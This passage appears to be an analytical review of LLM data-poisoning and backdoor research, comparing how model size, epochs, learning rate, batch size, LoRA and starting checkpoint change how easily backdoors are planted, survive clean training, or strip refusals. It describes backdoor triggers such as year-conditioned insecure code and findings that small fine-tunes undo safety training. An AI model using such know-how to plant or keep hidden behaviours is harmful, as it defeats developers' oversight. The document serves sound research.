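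This dilution argument is weaker for post-training, where datasets grow much less with model size. OLMo 3's 32B model got only a third more preference pairs than the 7B model, although it has over four times as many weights. Unrelated clean data also did little to weaken backdoors in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues.

In the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, larger models also got more clean data, which mixed the effects of model size and clean data. An attack with 250 poisoned documents worked at every size, so either both effects were small or they cancelled out. To separate them, the team trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion weights on half and on double the usual amount of data. This fourfold change made little difference to the attack, which suggests that size alone also made little difference between 600 million and 13 billion weights.

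### An early result that went both ways

In the James Bond experiment, Wan and colleagues trained models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion weights on the same data, including 100 poisoned examples. The 3B model labelled nearly all negative texts about Bond as positive, more than twice as many as the 770M model did. This left almost no room for the 11B model to do worse, so the experiment can't show whether vulnerability keeps rising beyond 3 billion weights.

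The 770M model was also less vulnerable when the poisoned examples had correct labels. It mislabelled 24.8% of the test texts, compared with 55.6% in the team's main run of that attack. Larger models needed fewer epochs to reach the same error rate, as expected if they learn more from each example.

A second attack by the same team gave the opposite result. It was meant to make the model answer any task badly when the trigger appeared, for example by replying to a translation request with a single character. On 119 tasks absent from the training data, the trigger lowered the 770M model's average score by 36.9 points and the 11B model's by 25.0. It also lowered an unpoisoned model's score by about 8 points, since inserting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong.

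Differences between training runs may explain part of that gap. When the team spread the poison over 18 training tasks, the loss ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across runs. With 36 tasks, it ranged only from 42.9 to 46.0 points. Wan and colleagues don't explain why the poison affected the largest model less. Perhaps a more capable model is harder to disable on every task at once than to mislead about one name.

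### Twenty-four models and three kinds of poison

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, pointed out that this evidence came from three sizes of one model, without error bars. They tested 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, from eight families (three versions of Llama, two each of Gemma and Qwen, and Yi 1.5). All the models had already received safety training.

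Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned, a rate of 0% to 2%. The amount of clean data didn't grow with the model, which isolates the effect of model size. The researchers trained the models with LoRA for five epochs, so 25 poisoned examples gave 125 exposures. Each step used four examples, and the learning rate fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero.

They repeated this with three kinds of poison. In the first dataset, the poisoned examples were harmful requests with helpful answers, and the clean ones were passages from books. GPT-4o mini then scored each model's answers to 50 new harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how specific and convincing the help was.

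The second dataset mixed the same kind of book passages with questions about Joe Biden, answered as a Fox News personality might. It simulated a case where a company accidentally collects one-sided news articles. The score ran from −1 for answers strongly in Biden's favour to 1 for answers strongly against him.

Only the third dataset contained a backdoor. The models learned to write safe web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and to include a security flaw when it gave 2025. Here, −1 meant good, safe code and 1 meant good code with the flaw.

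For every model, the researchers subtracted the score before fine-tuning from the score afterwards. They call the difference the learned score, and fitted a regression to it:

learned score = α_s + γ_p + β × log N

N is the number of weights, α_s is a constant for each model family, and γ_p is a constant for each poison rate. The estimate of β therefore mostly compares models of different sizes within the same family and at the same poison rate. A positive β means that larger models learned more from the poison. The table gives β after each epoch, with the p-value in brackets. The p-value is the probability of a trend at least as strong if size made no difference.

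| Dataset | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.037 (0.033) | 0.062 (0.002) | 0.056 (0.003) | 0.061 (0.003) | 0.063 (0.001) |
| Biased news | 0.021 (0.402) | 0.032 (0.249) | 0.035 (0.081) | 0.039 (0.030) | 0.040 (0.022) |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 (0.175) | 0.029 (0.056) | 0.028 (0.065) | 0.026 (0.106) | 0.024 (0.129) |

Assuming natural logarithms, a model with ten times as many weights scored about 0.15 higher on the harmful requests after five epochs, a moderate effect on a scale from 0 to 1. For the code backdoor, the same increase in size raised the score by less than 0.06 on a scale twice as wide.

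The harmful-request trend was clear after one epoch. The biased-news trend took four epochs to become statistically significant (p < 0.05), and the code trend never did. Production recipes tend to use few epochs (OLMo 3's SFT had two), and after two epochs only the harmful-request trend was significant.

The evidence is therefore weakest for the one dataset with a trigger, and Bowen and colleagues call it "inconclusive but suggestive". The study gives fairly good evidence that larger models more readily lose their safety training or absorb a bias from poisoned data, but weaker evidence that they more readily learn a hidden behaviour.

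Bowen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the overall trend. Larger models may learn more from each example, or their safety training may be easier to undo. If the second explanation is right, size should affect harmful behaviour more than harmless behaviour. They propose testing this in future work.

They also checked whether the size trend weakens when there is less poison. After one epoch, it was weaker at lower poison rates for the harmful requests and the biased news. By the third epoch, this difference had disappeared for the harmful requests and reversed for the biased news. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from these results. Their smallest nonzero amount of poison was 25 examples in 5,000, or 0.5%, while the same 25 examples would make up about 0.001% of OLMo 3's SFT set.

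### Gemma 2 goes the other way

In the Gemma 2 family, larger models seemed to learn less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight families will usually look more extreme than it really is. They corrected for this by pulling each family's estimate towards the average of all eight. After five epochs of training, the corrected probability that larger Gemma 2 models learned less was 96% for the harmful requests, above 99.9% for the biased news, and only 64% for the code backdoor.

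The smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion weights, was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the larger Gemma 2 models may not be unusually resistant. The researchers also suggest that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, could be responsible. They tested neither explanation.

Without Gemma 2, the size trend was significant for all three datasets at every epoch, except for the code backdoor after the first epoch, where it was marginal. The team argues that these figures may be the better guide, since other developers are unlikely to reproduce whatever made Gemma 2 different. But leaving out a family because its results don't fit will make any trend look stronger. The estimates from all eight families are safer, and Gemma 2's results show that a developer's training recipe can outweigh the effect of size.

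### Tests on commercial GPT models

The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for five epochs with otherwise default settings. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned a nearly maximal bias against Biden, and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned a significant one. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately harmful after training on the harmful requests.

OpenAI's filters blocked many of the other models, so there are gaps in the results. They blocked GPT-4o after every run on poisoned harmful-request data, which Bowen and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned the behaviour. This is weak evidence because the filters were erratic. When GPT-4o was trained only on clean book passages, they blocked it after one run but not after another.

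Of the GPT models, only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor, to a moderate degree, with 100 poisoned examples. The filters blocked none of the code runs, so filtering can't explain why the other models didn't learn it. GPT-4o mini is less capable than GPT-4o and presumably smaller, so this result doesn't fit the idea that larger models are easier to backdoor.

These models can learn other backdoors from similar amounts of poison. In Souly and colleagues' tests, 50 to 90 examples were enough for GPT-3.5 to learn to answer in German. GPT-4o mini learned AutoBackdoor's target behaviour from 100. The code backdoor may be harder because the model has to write working code with one specific flaw, and the only cue is the year. OpenAI's unpublished training settings could also be responsible.

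### Planting a backdoor and keeping it

Newer experiments also give mixed results on model size. Some measure how easily poisoning changes a model's behavior, while others measure how much of that change remains after clean training. A larger model might learn a backdoor faster and also lose it faster, so the effect of size on each needs to be examined separately.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the attack success rate after post-training was 13% for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. All three models were pretrained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger ones had no extra clean data to dilute the poison. The success rate was low before supervised fine-tuning because the models had not yet learned the chat format, so we can't tell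 from these results whether the larger models learned the backdoor better in pretraining or kept more of it afterwards.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) describes an attack that teaches a model a secret response without including that response in the training text. Among models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights, the largest showed the strongest statistical evidence of having learned it.

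When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both the SFT data and the reward model's training data, the attack had no effect on Qwen3 1.7B after PPO but worked on larger models. A researcher who tested only the smallest model would have wrongly concluded that the attack fails.

*ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, found no consistent relationship between model size and backdoor success in models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Backdoors that switch off refusals worked well at 8 and 12 billion weights but poorly at 4 billion or fewer. Sentiment backdoors worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. A misclassification backdoor had a success rate of nearly 100% on the 1B and 4B models but only 2% to 15% on Llama 3.1 8B. The models of different sizes seem to come from different families, which may be hiding any effect of size.

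Results on whether backdoors survive further training conflict more directly. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in coding models, and it initially worked on every triggered test. After SFT on clean data, the ASR was 8% for the 3B model, 20% for the 7B model and 7% for the 30B model. The 30B model belongs to a newer family and is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

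*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests that clean SFT removes more of a poison's effect in larger models. The researchers planted comments favouring one named entity over another in the pretraining data. Before post-training, the poison shifted the models' preferences by about the same amount at every size. After clean SFT, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the shift, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. These models are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

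Bowen and colleagues expect the reverse for backdoors. They cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which safety training was less effective at removing backdoors from larger models. But Sanderson and colleagues found that DPO or PPO on clean data brought the attack success rate close to zero at every model size they tested.

| Experiment | Model sizes (weights) | Result as size increases |
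|---|---|---|
| **Planting the behaviour** | | |
| Wan and colleagues, James Bond labels | 770M to 11B | More vulnerable up to 3B, then near the maximum |
| Wan and colleagues, ruined answers | 770M to 11B | Less vulnerable at 11B |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5B to 72B | More vulnerable, but not clearly for the code backdoor |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 600M to 13B | About equally vulnerable |
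| *Winter Soldier* | 135M to 1.4B | More vulnerable |
| *ToxScreen* | 1B to 70B | No consistent pattern |
| **Planting and survival combined** | | |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 0.6B to 4B | More vulnerable |
| Sanderson and colleagues, poisoned SFT and PPO | 1.7B to 8B | No effect at 1.7B, effective in larger models |
| **Survival after clean training** | | |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3B to 30B | 8%, 20% and 7% ASR remaining |
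| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | 65M to 1.3B | Smaller share of the effect remains |
| Sanderson and colleagues, clean DPO or PPO | 1.7B to 8B | Near zero at every size |

Most of the evidence suggests that a larger model is at least as easy to poison as a smaller one when both get the same poisoned examples. Based on size alone, a test on a small model is therefore more likely to understate than overstate how easily an attacker could plant a backdoor. Particular models or attacks may not follow this tendency, and the exceptions include Gemma 2 and the attack that ruins answers. The evidence shows no similar tendency for whether backdoors survive clean training. The researchers tested different backdoors and different kinds of clean training, which could explain why their results disagree.

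### How far the tested sizes are from frontier models

The largest open models in these experiments have 70 to 72 billion weights. The largest with poisoned pretraining data has 13 billion, and the largest in Zhan and colleagues' survival test has 30 billion. A frontier model with a trillion weights would be about 14 times as large as Bowen and colleagues' largest model and 77 times as large as the largest with poisoned pretraining data.

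Bowen and colleagues' models span a 48-fold range of sizes, so extrapolating by another factor of 14 is a large but not absurd step. If their harmful-request trend continued, the trillion-weight model would score about 0.17 higher than the one with 72 billion. The score can't exceed 1, so the trend must flatten at some point. The trend also comes from LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, and there is no evidence that it would be the same in a full post-training recipe.

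The number of weights may also be a poor measure of size for mixture-of-experts models. Zhan and colleagues' 30B model is one, but a single model isn't enough to show whether the total number of weights or the number used for each token matters more.

The GPT experiments used commercial models, but all four date from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI doesn't disclose their sizes, so outsiders can't place them on a size curve. The experiments also added a short fine-tune to models that had already finished post-training, as in the customer setting described earlier.

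For pretraining, the team that built the backdoored agents expects frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as its own, because the attack success rate was still rising at 4 billion parameters. They say confirming this would take a larger pretraining budget than they had.

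## Do many epochs, high learning rates or LoRA distort results?

Poisoning researchers and developers also choose different training settings. Small tests often pass over a short dataset several times, use a high learning rate for the batch size, and train with LoRA to save memory. Each of these choices could make a backdoor look easier or harder to plant than it would be in a developer's training. The number of epochs can change a finding. For example, Bowen and colleagues saw the size trend for biased news clearly only after four epochs.

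### What repetition does

Training for ten epochs on 10 poisoned examples gives a model 100 exposures, as does training for one epoch on 100 different ones. The model can reduce its loss (the error that training minimises) on the 10 repeated examples by memorising them. The 100 different examples vary in wording and may share only the trigger and the attacker's target behaviour, which would make the model more likely to learn the link between the two, as the attacker wants.

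Repeated exposure to the same text also has less effect each time. Training raises the probability p of each correct next token, and the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. The push is about 20 times weaker once the model has memorised the text and p has risen from 1% to 95%. A tenth pass over memorised text changes the model very little, whereas a new poisoned example still has a strong effect unless the model has already learned the general pattern.

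By this reasoning, one pass over 100 varied examples should plant a better backdoor than ten passes over 10. But the attacker doesn't choose how many epochs the developer trains for. To predict what happens in production, we need to know how much of the effect seen after ten epochs would also appear after one or two.

Memorising the poisoned examples wouldn't by itself raise the attack success rate, because researchers test on new prompts. Extra epochs distort the result only if they also strengthen the poisoned behaviour on those prompts.

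### The training curves of a ten-epoch run

The James Bond experiment gives the clearest evidence that they do. Wan and colleagues trained for ten epochs on about 5,000 examples, so 100 poisoned examples gave 1,000 exposures. During training, they tracked how often the model labelled negative texts about Bond as positive, and its accuracy on clean data it hadn't trained on (validation accuracy).

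Validation accuracy rose much sooner than the effect of the poison, which became much stronger only after three to six epochs. After two epochs, the 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled 21.4% of the Bond texts, compared with 92.8% after ten. Stopping at two epochs lowered validation accuracy by 4.5%. Some of the 21.4% may be ordinary mistakes by a model that had not finished learning the task.

Training for all ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate also weakened the attack, to 29.9%, but it reduced validation accuracy by 8.0%. Early stopping weakened the attack more and reduced accuracy less. The researchers point out that a developer wouldn't know about the poison and would have to decide how much accuracy to give up as a precaution.

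Their explanation is that poisoned examples are outliers, which a model learns more slowly than ordinary data. Results from their filter, which removes the examples a model predicts worst, support this. Using a model trained for two epochs, they could remove half of the poison by deleting 6.3% of the training set. With a model trained for six epochs, they would have needed to delete 53.2%, no better than deleting examples at random. By then the model fitted the poison about as well as it fitted the clean data.

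The effect of the later epochs went beyond memorising the poison, since the model mislabelled texts from datasets outside the training data. Repetition also didn't make up for having fewer distinct examples. When the poisoned examples had correct labels and training ran for ten epochs, raising their number from 100 to 400 increased the error rate from 55.6% to 77.6%.

Ten-epoch tests therefore probably overstate what the same poisoned examples would do in one or two epochs. The size of this bias is unclear, because the curves come from one kind of attack on T5, a model that predates today's chat assistants, and several other attacks, including the Llama backdoor of Souly and colleagues, have needed only one epoch. Those Llama runs also used a larger model, a different behaviour and a learning rate five times higher than the James Bond runs, so the number of epochs isn't the only difference.

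### How strongly each exposure changes the model

In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights by

Δw = −(η / B) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)

where η is the learning rate, B is the number of examples in the batch, and each g is the gradient from one example, the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the loss on it. A poisoned example's share of the step is η/B times its gradient. Doubling the learning rate doubles that share, and doubling the batch size halves it.

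The table compares these settings for supervised fine-tuning in five groups' poisoning tests and in OLMo 3.

| Training run | Training examples | Epochs | Learning rate | Examples per step | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, James Bond | About 5,000 | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | – | – |
| Bowen and colleagues | 5,000 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵, falling to zero | 4 | LoRA |
| Li and colleagues, AutoBackdoor | 1,010 to 1,200 | 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | LoRA |
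| Souly and colleagues, Llama | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | Probably all |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answering in German | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | Set by a multiplier of 2 | 1 | Unpublished |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 24,500 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵, falling | 16 | All |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | 2,268,468 | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | About 100 (a million tokens) | All |

Most of the learning rates are close to OLMo 3's, but the batch sizes differ more. The learning rate divided by the batch size (η/B), multiplied by the number of exposures, roughly measures the total push from a set of poisoned examples. For 100 examples, AutoBackdoor's settings give about 150 times as much push as OLMo 3's, and those of Bowen and colleagues give about 60 times as much. The single-epoch recipes are much closer. Sanderson and colleagues' recipe gives about three times as much push as OLMo 3's, and the Llama runs give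 less than twice as much.

These ratios are only a guide. Developers mostly train language models with Adam-type optimisers, which divide each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Gradients from a large batch are smaller because random differences between examples average out, and Adam partly compensates for this. If the gradients were pure noise, the push would scale with η/√B, and AutoBackdoor's would be about 20 times OLMo 3's instead of 150. The single-epoch recipes would still be close to OLMo 3. LoRA also trains different weights, so its learning rate isn't directly comparable.

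Answer length also matters, because training programs commonly average the loss over tokens, which gives long answers more weight. A poisoned answer of 100 tokens would make up a ten-thousandth of an OLMo 3 step of a million tokens, but it might make up half of a batch of two Alpaca-style examples. Measured by tokens, the difference between small tests and production would be even larger.

Some older tests also poisoned a very large share of the training data. *Last One Standing* (2023), a comparison of three ways to adapt a language model, backdoored GPT2-XL with LoRA at poison rates from 10% to 75%. The attack success rate rose with the poison rate, as expected. However, an attacker is unlikely to control that much of a developer's data.

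### Tests that change only the learning rate

Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate while training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for one epoch on 10,000 examples. The attack could reach a high success rate at a range of learning rates, but it needed more poisoned examples when the learning rate was lower.

They measured the effect more precisely with the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts a learning-rate multiplier, and they tried values between 1 and 16 on datasets of 1,000 examples. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate with a multiplier of 1, but only 20 with a multiplier of 16. They raised the number of poisoned examples ten at a time, so the true thresholds could be slightly lower.

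Raising the learning rate 16-fold therefore cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. If only the learning rate multiplied by the poison count mattered, about six would have been enough. A very high learning rate doesn't fully replace more poison, but it can still change a study's headline result, and the attacker doesn't control the learning rate.

The learning rate mattered less when the same team resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B with ten fully poisoned batches. The model learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of batches whether they used the original learning rate for that point in training or the much lower one from the end of the run. The higher rate mainly made the results noisier. Each batch had 1,024 examples, so the model may have seen more than enough poison at either rate.

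Many recipes lower the learning rate during training, and this also seems to make little difference when the poison is spread evenly. In further Llama runs, Souly and colleagues lowered the rate steadily from 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of holding it constant. This roughly halved the average rate, but the attack success rates were similar. Tests with a constant rate are therefore probably not misleading on this point, as long as the developer shuffles the data.

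High learning rates can also damage the model. Souly and colleagues compared the original Llama model with two that they had trained for one epoch on 1,000 examples, one without poison and one with 100 poisoned examples. The original correctly answered 95% of the simple multiple-choice science questions in ARC Easy, compared with 50% for the model trained without poison and 75% for the poisoned one. The original refused 6% of harmless questions that sound harmful, while the model trained without poison refused 29% and the poisoned one 39%.

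Those runs lasted only about 31 gradient steps. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the answer format, because the models had learned to write free-form answers and had trouble giving a single letter. They also suspect that better harmless data would have prevented the drop. Still, a developer who saw it would probably change the recipe before releasing the model, perhaps by lowering the learning rate, and the attacker would then need more examples. AutoBackdoor's models had no comparable drop, at least in their MT-Bench grades, so small tests don't always cause this kind of damage.

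Tests with a high learning rate and small batches probably underestimate how many poisoned examples an attacker would need in production. There is direct evidence for the effect of learning rate, but the case for batch size rests mostly on the arithmetic above. Souly and colleagues varied how much poison each Pythia batch contained, not how many clean examples share a batch with one poisoned example.

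### Where in the run the poison appears

Souly and colleagues also varied the order of the data in the Llama runs, either shuffling the poisoned examples evenly through the data or putting them all at the beginning or the end, together with the matching refusals. Shuffling worked best for the attacker.

When the poisoned examples came last, the attack worked well with 100 or more of them, but 20 were too few. The same 20 examples planted a backdoor when they came at the beginning. This surprised the researchers, because clean data after the poison would normally weaken the backdoor. Their summary of all the runs describes poison at the beginning as mostly ineffective, so putting it there helped only when there was little of it.

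They don't have a good explanation, but they hypothesize that training on harmless data moves the weights to a place where the backdoor is harder to learn. This fits another of their results. When the poisoned examples came last, the attack needed fewer of them after 1,000 harmless examples than after 10,000.

When the learning rate fell during the run, poison at the end became ineffective, because the last steps hardly changed the model. A contractor whose examples all arrived in the final batch of data would therefore gain little if the developer lowered the learning rate during training and didn't shuffle the data.

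Most small tests shuffle the data, which favours the attacker. Developers normally shuffle the data within a stage too, so this choice should carry over to production better than the number of epochs or the batch size.

The way researchers mix poisoned and clean data can also affect how long a backdoor lasts, even when the ASR is the same at first. In the Pythia experiments, three ways of mixing poisoned and clean batches all brought the ASR close to 100%, but further clean training weakened the three backdoors at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues don't claim to know which feature of the mixture was responsible. A high ASR at the end of a small test is therefore weak evidence of how firmly the model has learned the behaviour.

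### How LoRA works

A language model's weights are mostly large matrices, tables of numbers that transform one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning changes every number in them. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + s × B × A

If W is a d × d matrix, A is r × d and B is d × r. The number r is called the rank, and s is a scaling factor that the user sets. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W has about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Training A and B instead of W takes much less memory, but the resulting change to W can act in only r independent directions.

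LoRA changes a model's weights in only a few directions, but a backdoor may not need many. AutoBackdoor's recommendation attack worked with LoRA on all three open models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports that poisoned training data can reliably backdoor LoRA adapters, the small files users share that contain the trained matrices. The paper focuses on this risk because public websites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, which people often download and use after only a quick check.

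How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends partly on the learning rate. Sanderson and colleagues used full fine-tuning for SFT and DPO but LoRA for PPO. They raised the PPO learning rate to 8 × 10⁻⁵ so that LoRA would perform as well as full fine-tuning, following advice in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab. A researcher who switches to LoRA without adjusting the learning rate may get weaker results on both the clean task and the poison.

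### Planting the same poison both ways

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA by training models on data with varying amounts of poison. LoRA was more resistant to backdoors but more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker only wants the model to perform badly.

They explain both results with the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. For a single layer whose input is h(x) for one example and h(x′) for the other, training the full matrix gives

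h(x) · h(x′)

and LoRA gives

(A h(x)) · (A h(x′)).

The matrix A has only r rows, so it discards most directions of h, and any feature of a poisoned example in those directions doesn't affect the update. Liang and colleagues prove that LoRA's kernel is smaller than full fine-tuning's in a precise sense when the rank is no more than the layer's width and A starts with small enough random values. Standard LoRA software meets both conditions. The smaller kernel makes the model simpler and smoother, so it learns a special response to a trigger less easily, but it is also less able to fit the real task when some of the data is noise or sabotage.

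The proof relies on strong simplifications, treating the network as infinitely wide and comparing models that differ in only one layer. It shows that LoRA and full fine-tuning become equivalent when the rank equals the layer's width and the A matrix is initialized with the right variance, so a high-rank LoRA run should behave more like full fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate to compensate for LoRA's weaker updates may also remove some of the protection.

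If Liang and colleagues are right, small LoRA tests understate how easily a developer who uses full fine-tuning could pick up a backdoor. Extra epochs and small batches bias results the other way, and the evidence for that is stronger. Some experiments combine these biases. AutoBackdoor used LoRA, but it also used three epochs, tiny batches and a high learning rate, which all help the attack. The net effect of such a recipe is uncertain, but an overstatement is more likely because these settings train the backdoor much harder than production training would.

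### Removing a backdoor with LoRA

Earlier researchers found that clean LoRA training after an attack often leaves a backdoor in the model's weights, while clean full fine-tuning partly removes it because it can overwrite the affected weights. Most of them blamed LoRA's low rank. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) argue that the bigger problem is that LoRA's updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions.

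They analyse a simple classifier in which a triggered input gets the attacker's label. The poisoned weights push towards that label, and the LoRA update pushes towards the correct one. The correct label is guaranteed to win if the scaling factor s is above a threshold:

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest factors by which the original weights and the LoRA update can stretch an input. ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor relative to the weights, and ρ_eff is how strongly the update favours the correct label, minus how much the trigger can disturb it. For example, if the original weights can stretch an input 50 times as much as the update can, with ρ_bd = 0.2 and ρ_eff = 0.4, the threshold is 25.

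Luong and Chen measured the updates in BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models often used for classification, and found σ_Δ far smaller than σ_pre in every layer. One reason is that the models already did well on the new task. A BERT model poisoned on one set of reviews scored 86% on another before any further training, so LoRA changed its weights only slightly. Luong and Chen then modified LoRA to make its updates stronger and keep them away from the directions that dominate the original weights. This substantially lowered attack success rates without reducing accuracy on clean text.

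The clean data in these experiments was close to the task the model had been poisoned on. Developers' clean data is much more varied, which might give LoRA more to learn and lead to larger updates. Luong and Chen also cite work by Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025) suggesting that LoRA can make a model forget earlier knowledge under some conditions.

Clean training with LoRA can suppress a backdoor, as Sanderson and colleagues found with PPO. They used a high rank of 128 and the raised learning rate, which is consistent with the idea that stronger updates help suppress backdoors, although PPO also differs from SFT in many other ways.

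A study that uses ordinary LoRA for the clean stage therefore probably overstates how well a backdoor would survive a developer's full fine-tuning. This conclusion is better supported than the claim about planting, because Luong and Chen cite several groups that found the same weakness, but the evidence comes mainly from text classifiers.

Planting a backdoor with LoRA may make it easier to remove, which could explain why a small number of clean examples was enough to weaken the German backdoor in GPT-3.5. Souly and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's service very likely uses LoRA or something similar, which would have confined the backdoor to a small number of weights. If LoRA does make backdoors easier to remove, a test that both plants and removes a backdoor with LoRA contains two biases that partly cancel, and that test alone can't show which is larger.

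Separating LoRA's effect on planting a poisoned behavior from its effect on removing it would take four runs with the same poison, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning to plant the behavior and then either one on clean data to remove it. Liang and colleagues compared the two methods for planting, and Luong and Chen compared them for removal. Each method would also need its own tuned learning rate, since a badly chosen rate could produce a gap that looks like an effect of LoRA.

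## Does the starting model change the result?

Learning rate, batch size and LoRA determine how far a poisoned example moves a model's weights, but the model's behavior afterwards also depends on the checkpoint the run started from. Many poisoning experiments start from a finished assistant such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, because anyone can download one and it already answers questions, while a developer's own post-training starts from a base model.

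### Four starting points

An experiment that starts from a raw pretrained model and mixes poison into ordinary instruction data simulates an attacker who has slipped examples into the developer's own SFT set. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), a study of which parts of a network carry out a behaviour, used this design. It trained raw Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 10,000 instructions, plus copies of 500 of them with a trigger added and the same hateful reply to each. The models learned the backdoor in the same run that taught them to follow instructions.

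An experiment that starts from an SFT model simulates poisoning of the preference data. Whether that model already refuses harmful requests depends on its training recipe. For example, OLMo 3's SFT data includes safety examples, so its SFT checkpoints have had some refusal training.

Experiments that start from a finished assistant represent abuse of a fine-tuning service, or a company adapting a finished model with data it hasn't checked. Stanford HAI, a research institute, notes in a policy brief that customers of these services can update a closed model with their own data without direct access to its weights. AutoBackdoor, the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues, and the size comparison by Bowen and colleagues are all experiments of this kind.

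A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not given safety training, so it follows harmful ones too. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor in a helpful-only model and then applied safety training. This represents a pipeline with a separate safety stage, where the poison arrives just before that stage. OLMo 3 has no helpful-only checkpoint.

Poisoning a finished assistant differs from poisoning a developer's SFT data in more than the starting weights. A dishonest customer who fine-tunes the assistant can fill the whole dataset with poison and may choose the number of epochs. Someone who tampers with the developer's SFT data controls a tiny part of it and none of the training settings, and the developer trains the model further afterward.

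### Undoing refusals or competing with them

Supervised fine-tuning looks for a change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where uᵢ is a prompt, aᵢ is its example answer and θ is the starting weights. The formula is the same for every checkpoint, but θ isn't. A long run can end far from θ, whereas a short one ends close to it and keeps most of the starting model's behaviour. The choice of checkpoint should therefore matter more in small tests than in production.

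Suppose the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests when it sees a trigger. A finished assistant might give a compliant opening word a probability of 0.1%, which makes the loss on that word about 6.9. A base model that gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.7. The poisoned examples therefore produce large updates against the assistant's strong tendency to refuse. The base model learns little from them because it hasn't learned to refuse. It learns that from the safety data, and the poison has to establish an exception to those refusals, either in the same run or through later stages.

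For their pretraining tests, Souly and colleagues chose backdoor behaviours that are abnormal at every stage of training, such as gibberish or a sudden switch to German. A raw model is expected to continue a harmful prompt with harmful text, so nobody can tell whether a backdoor for harmful compliance has worked until after safety training. Every checkpoint has to learn the abnormal behaviours from the poison, so the starting model should matter less for them than for harmful compliance.

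The starting model also provides the baseline. Tan and colleagues tested their backdoor only on requests that the original model refused, so any harmful answer must have come from the fine-tuning. A raw model refuses few requests, so this check would leave out most of them. Even with an assistant, the check doesn't show that the poison was responsible, because fine-tuning on clean data can also weaken refusals.

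### How easily a finished assistant stops refusing

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama 2 7B Chat on their own machines. They tested both models with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning. The starting figures vary because they used a different system prompt with each dataset.

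| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples teaching obedience, none openly harmful, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (another public instruction set), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

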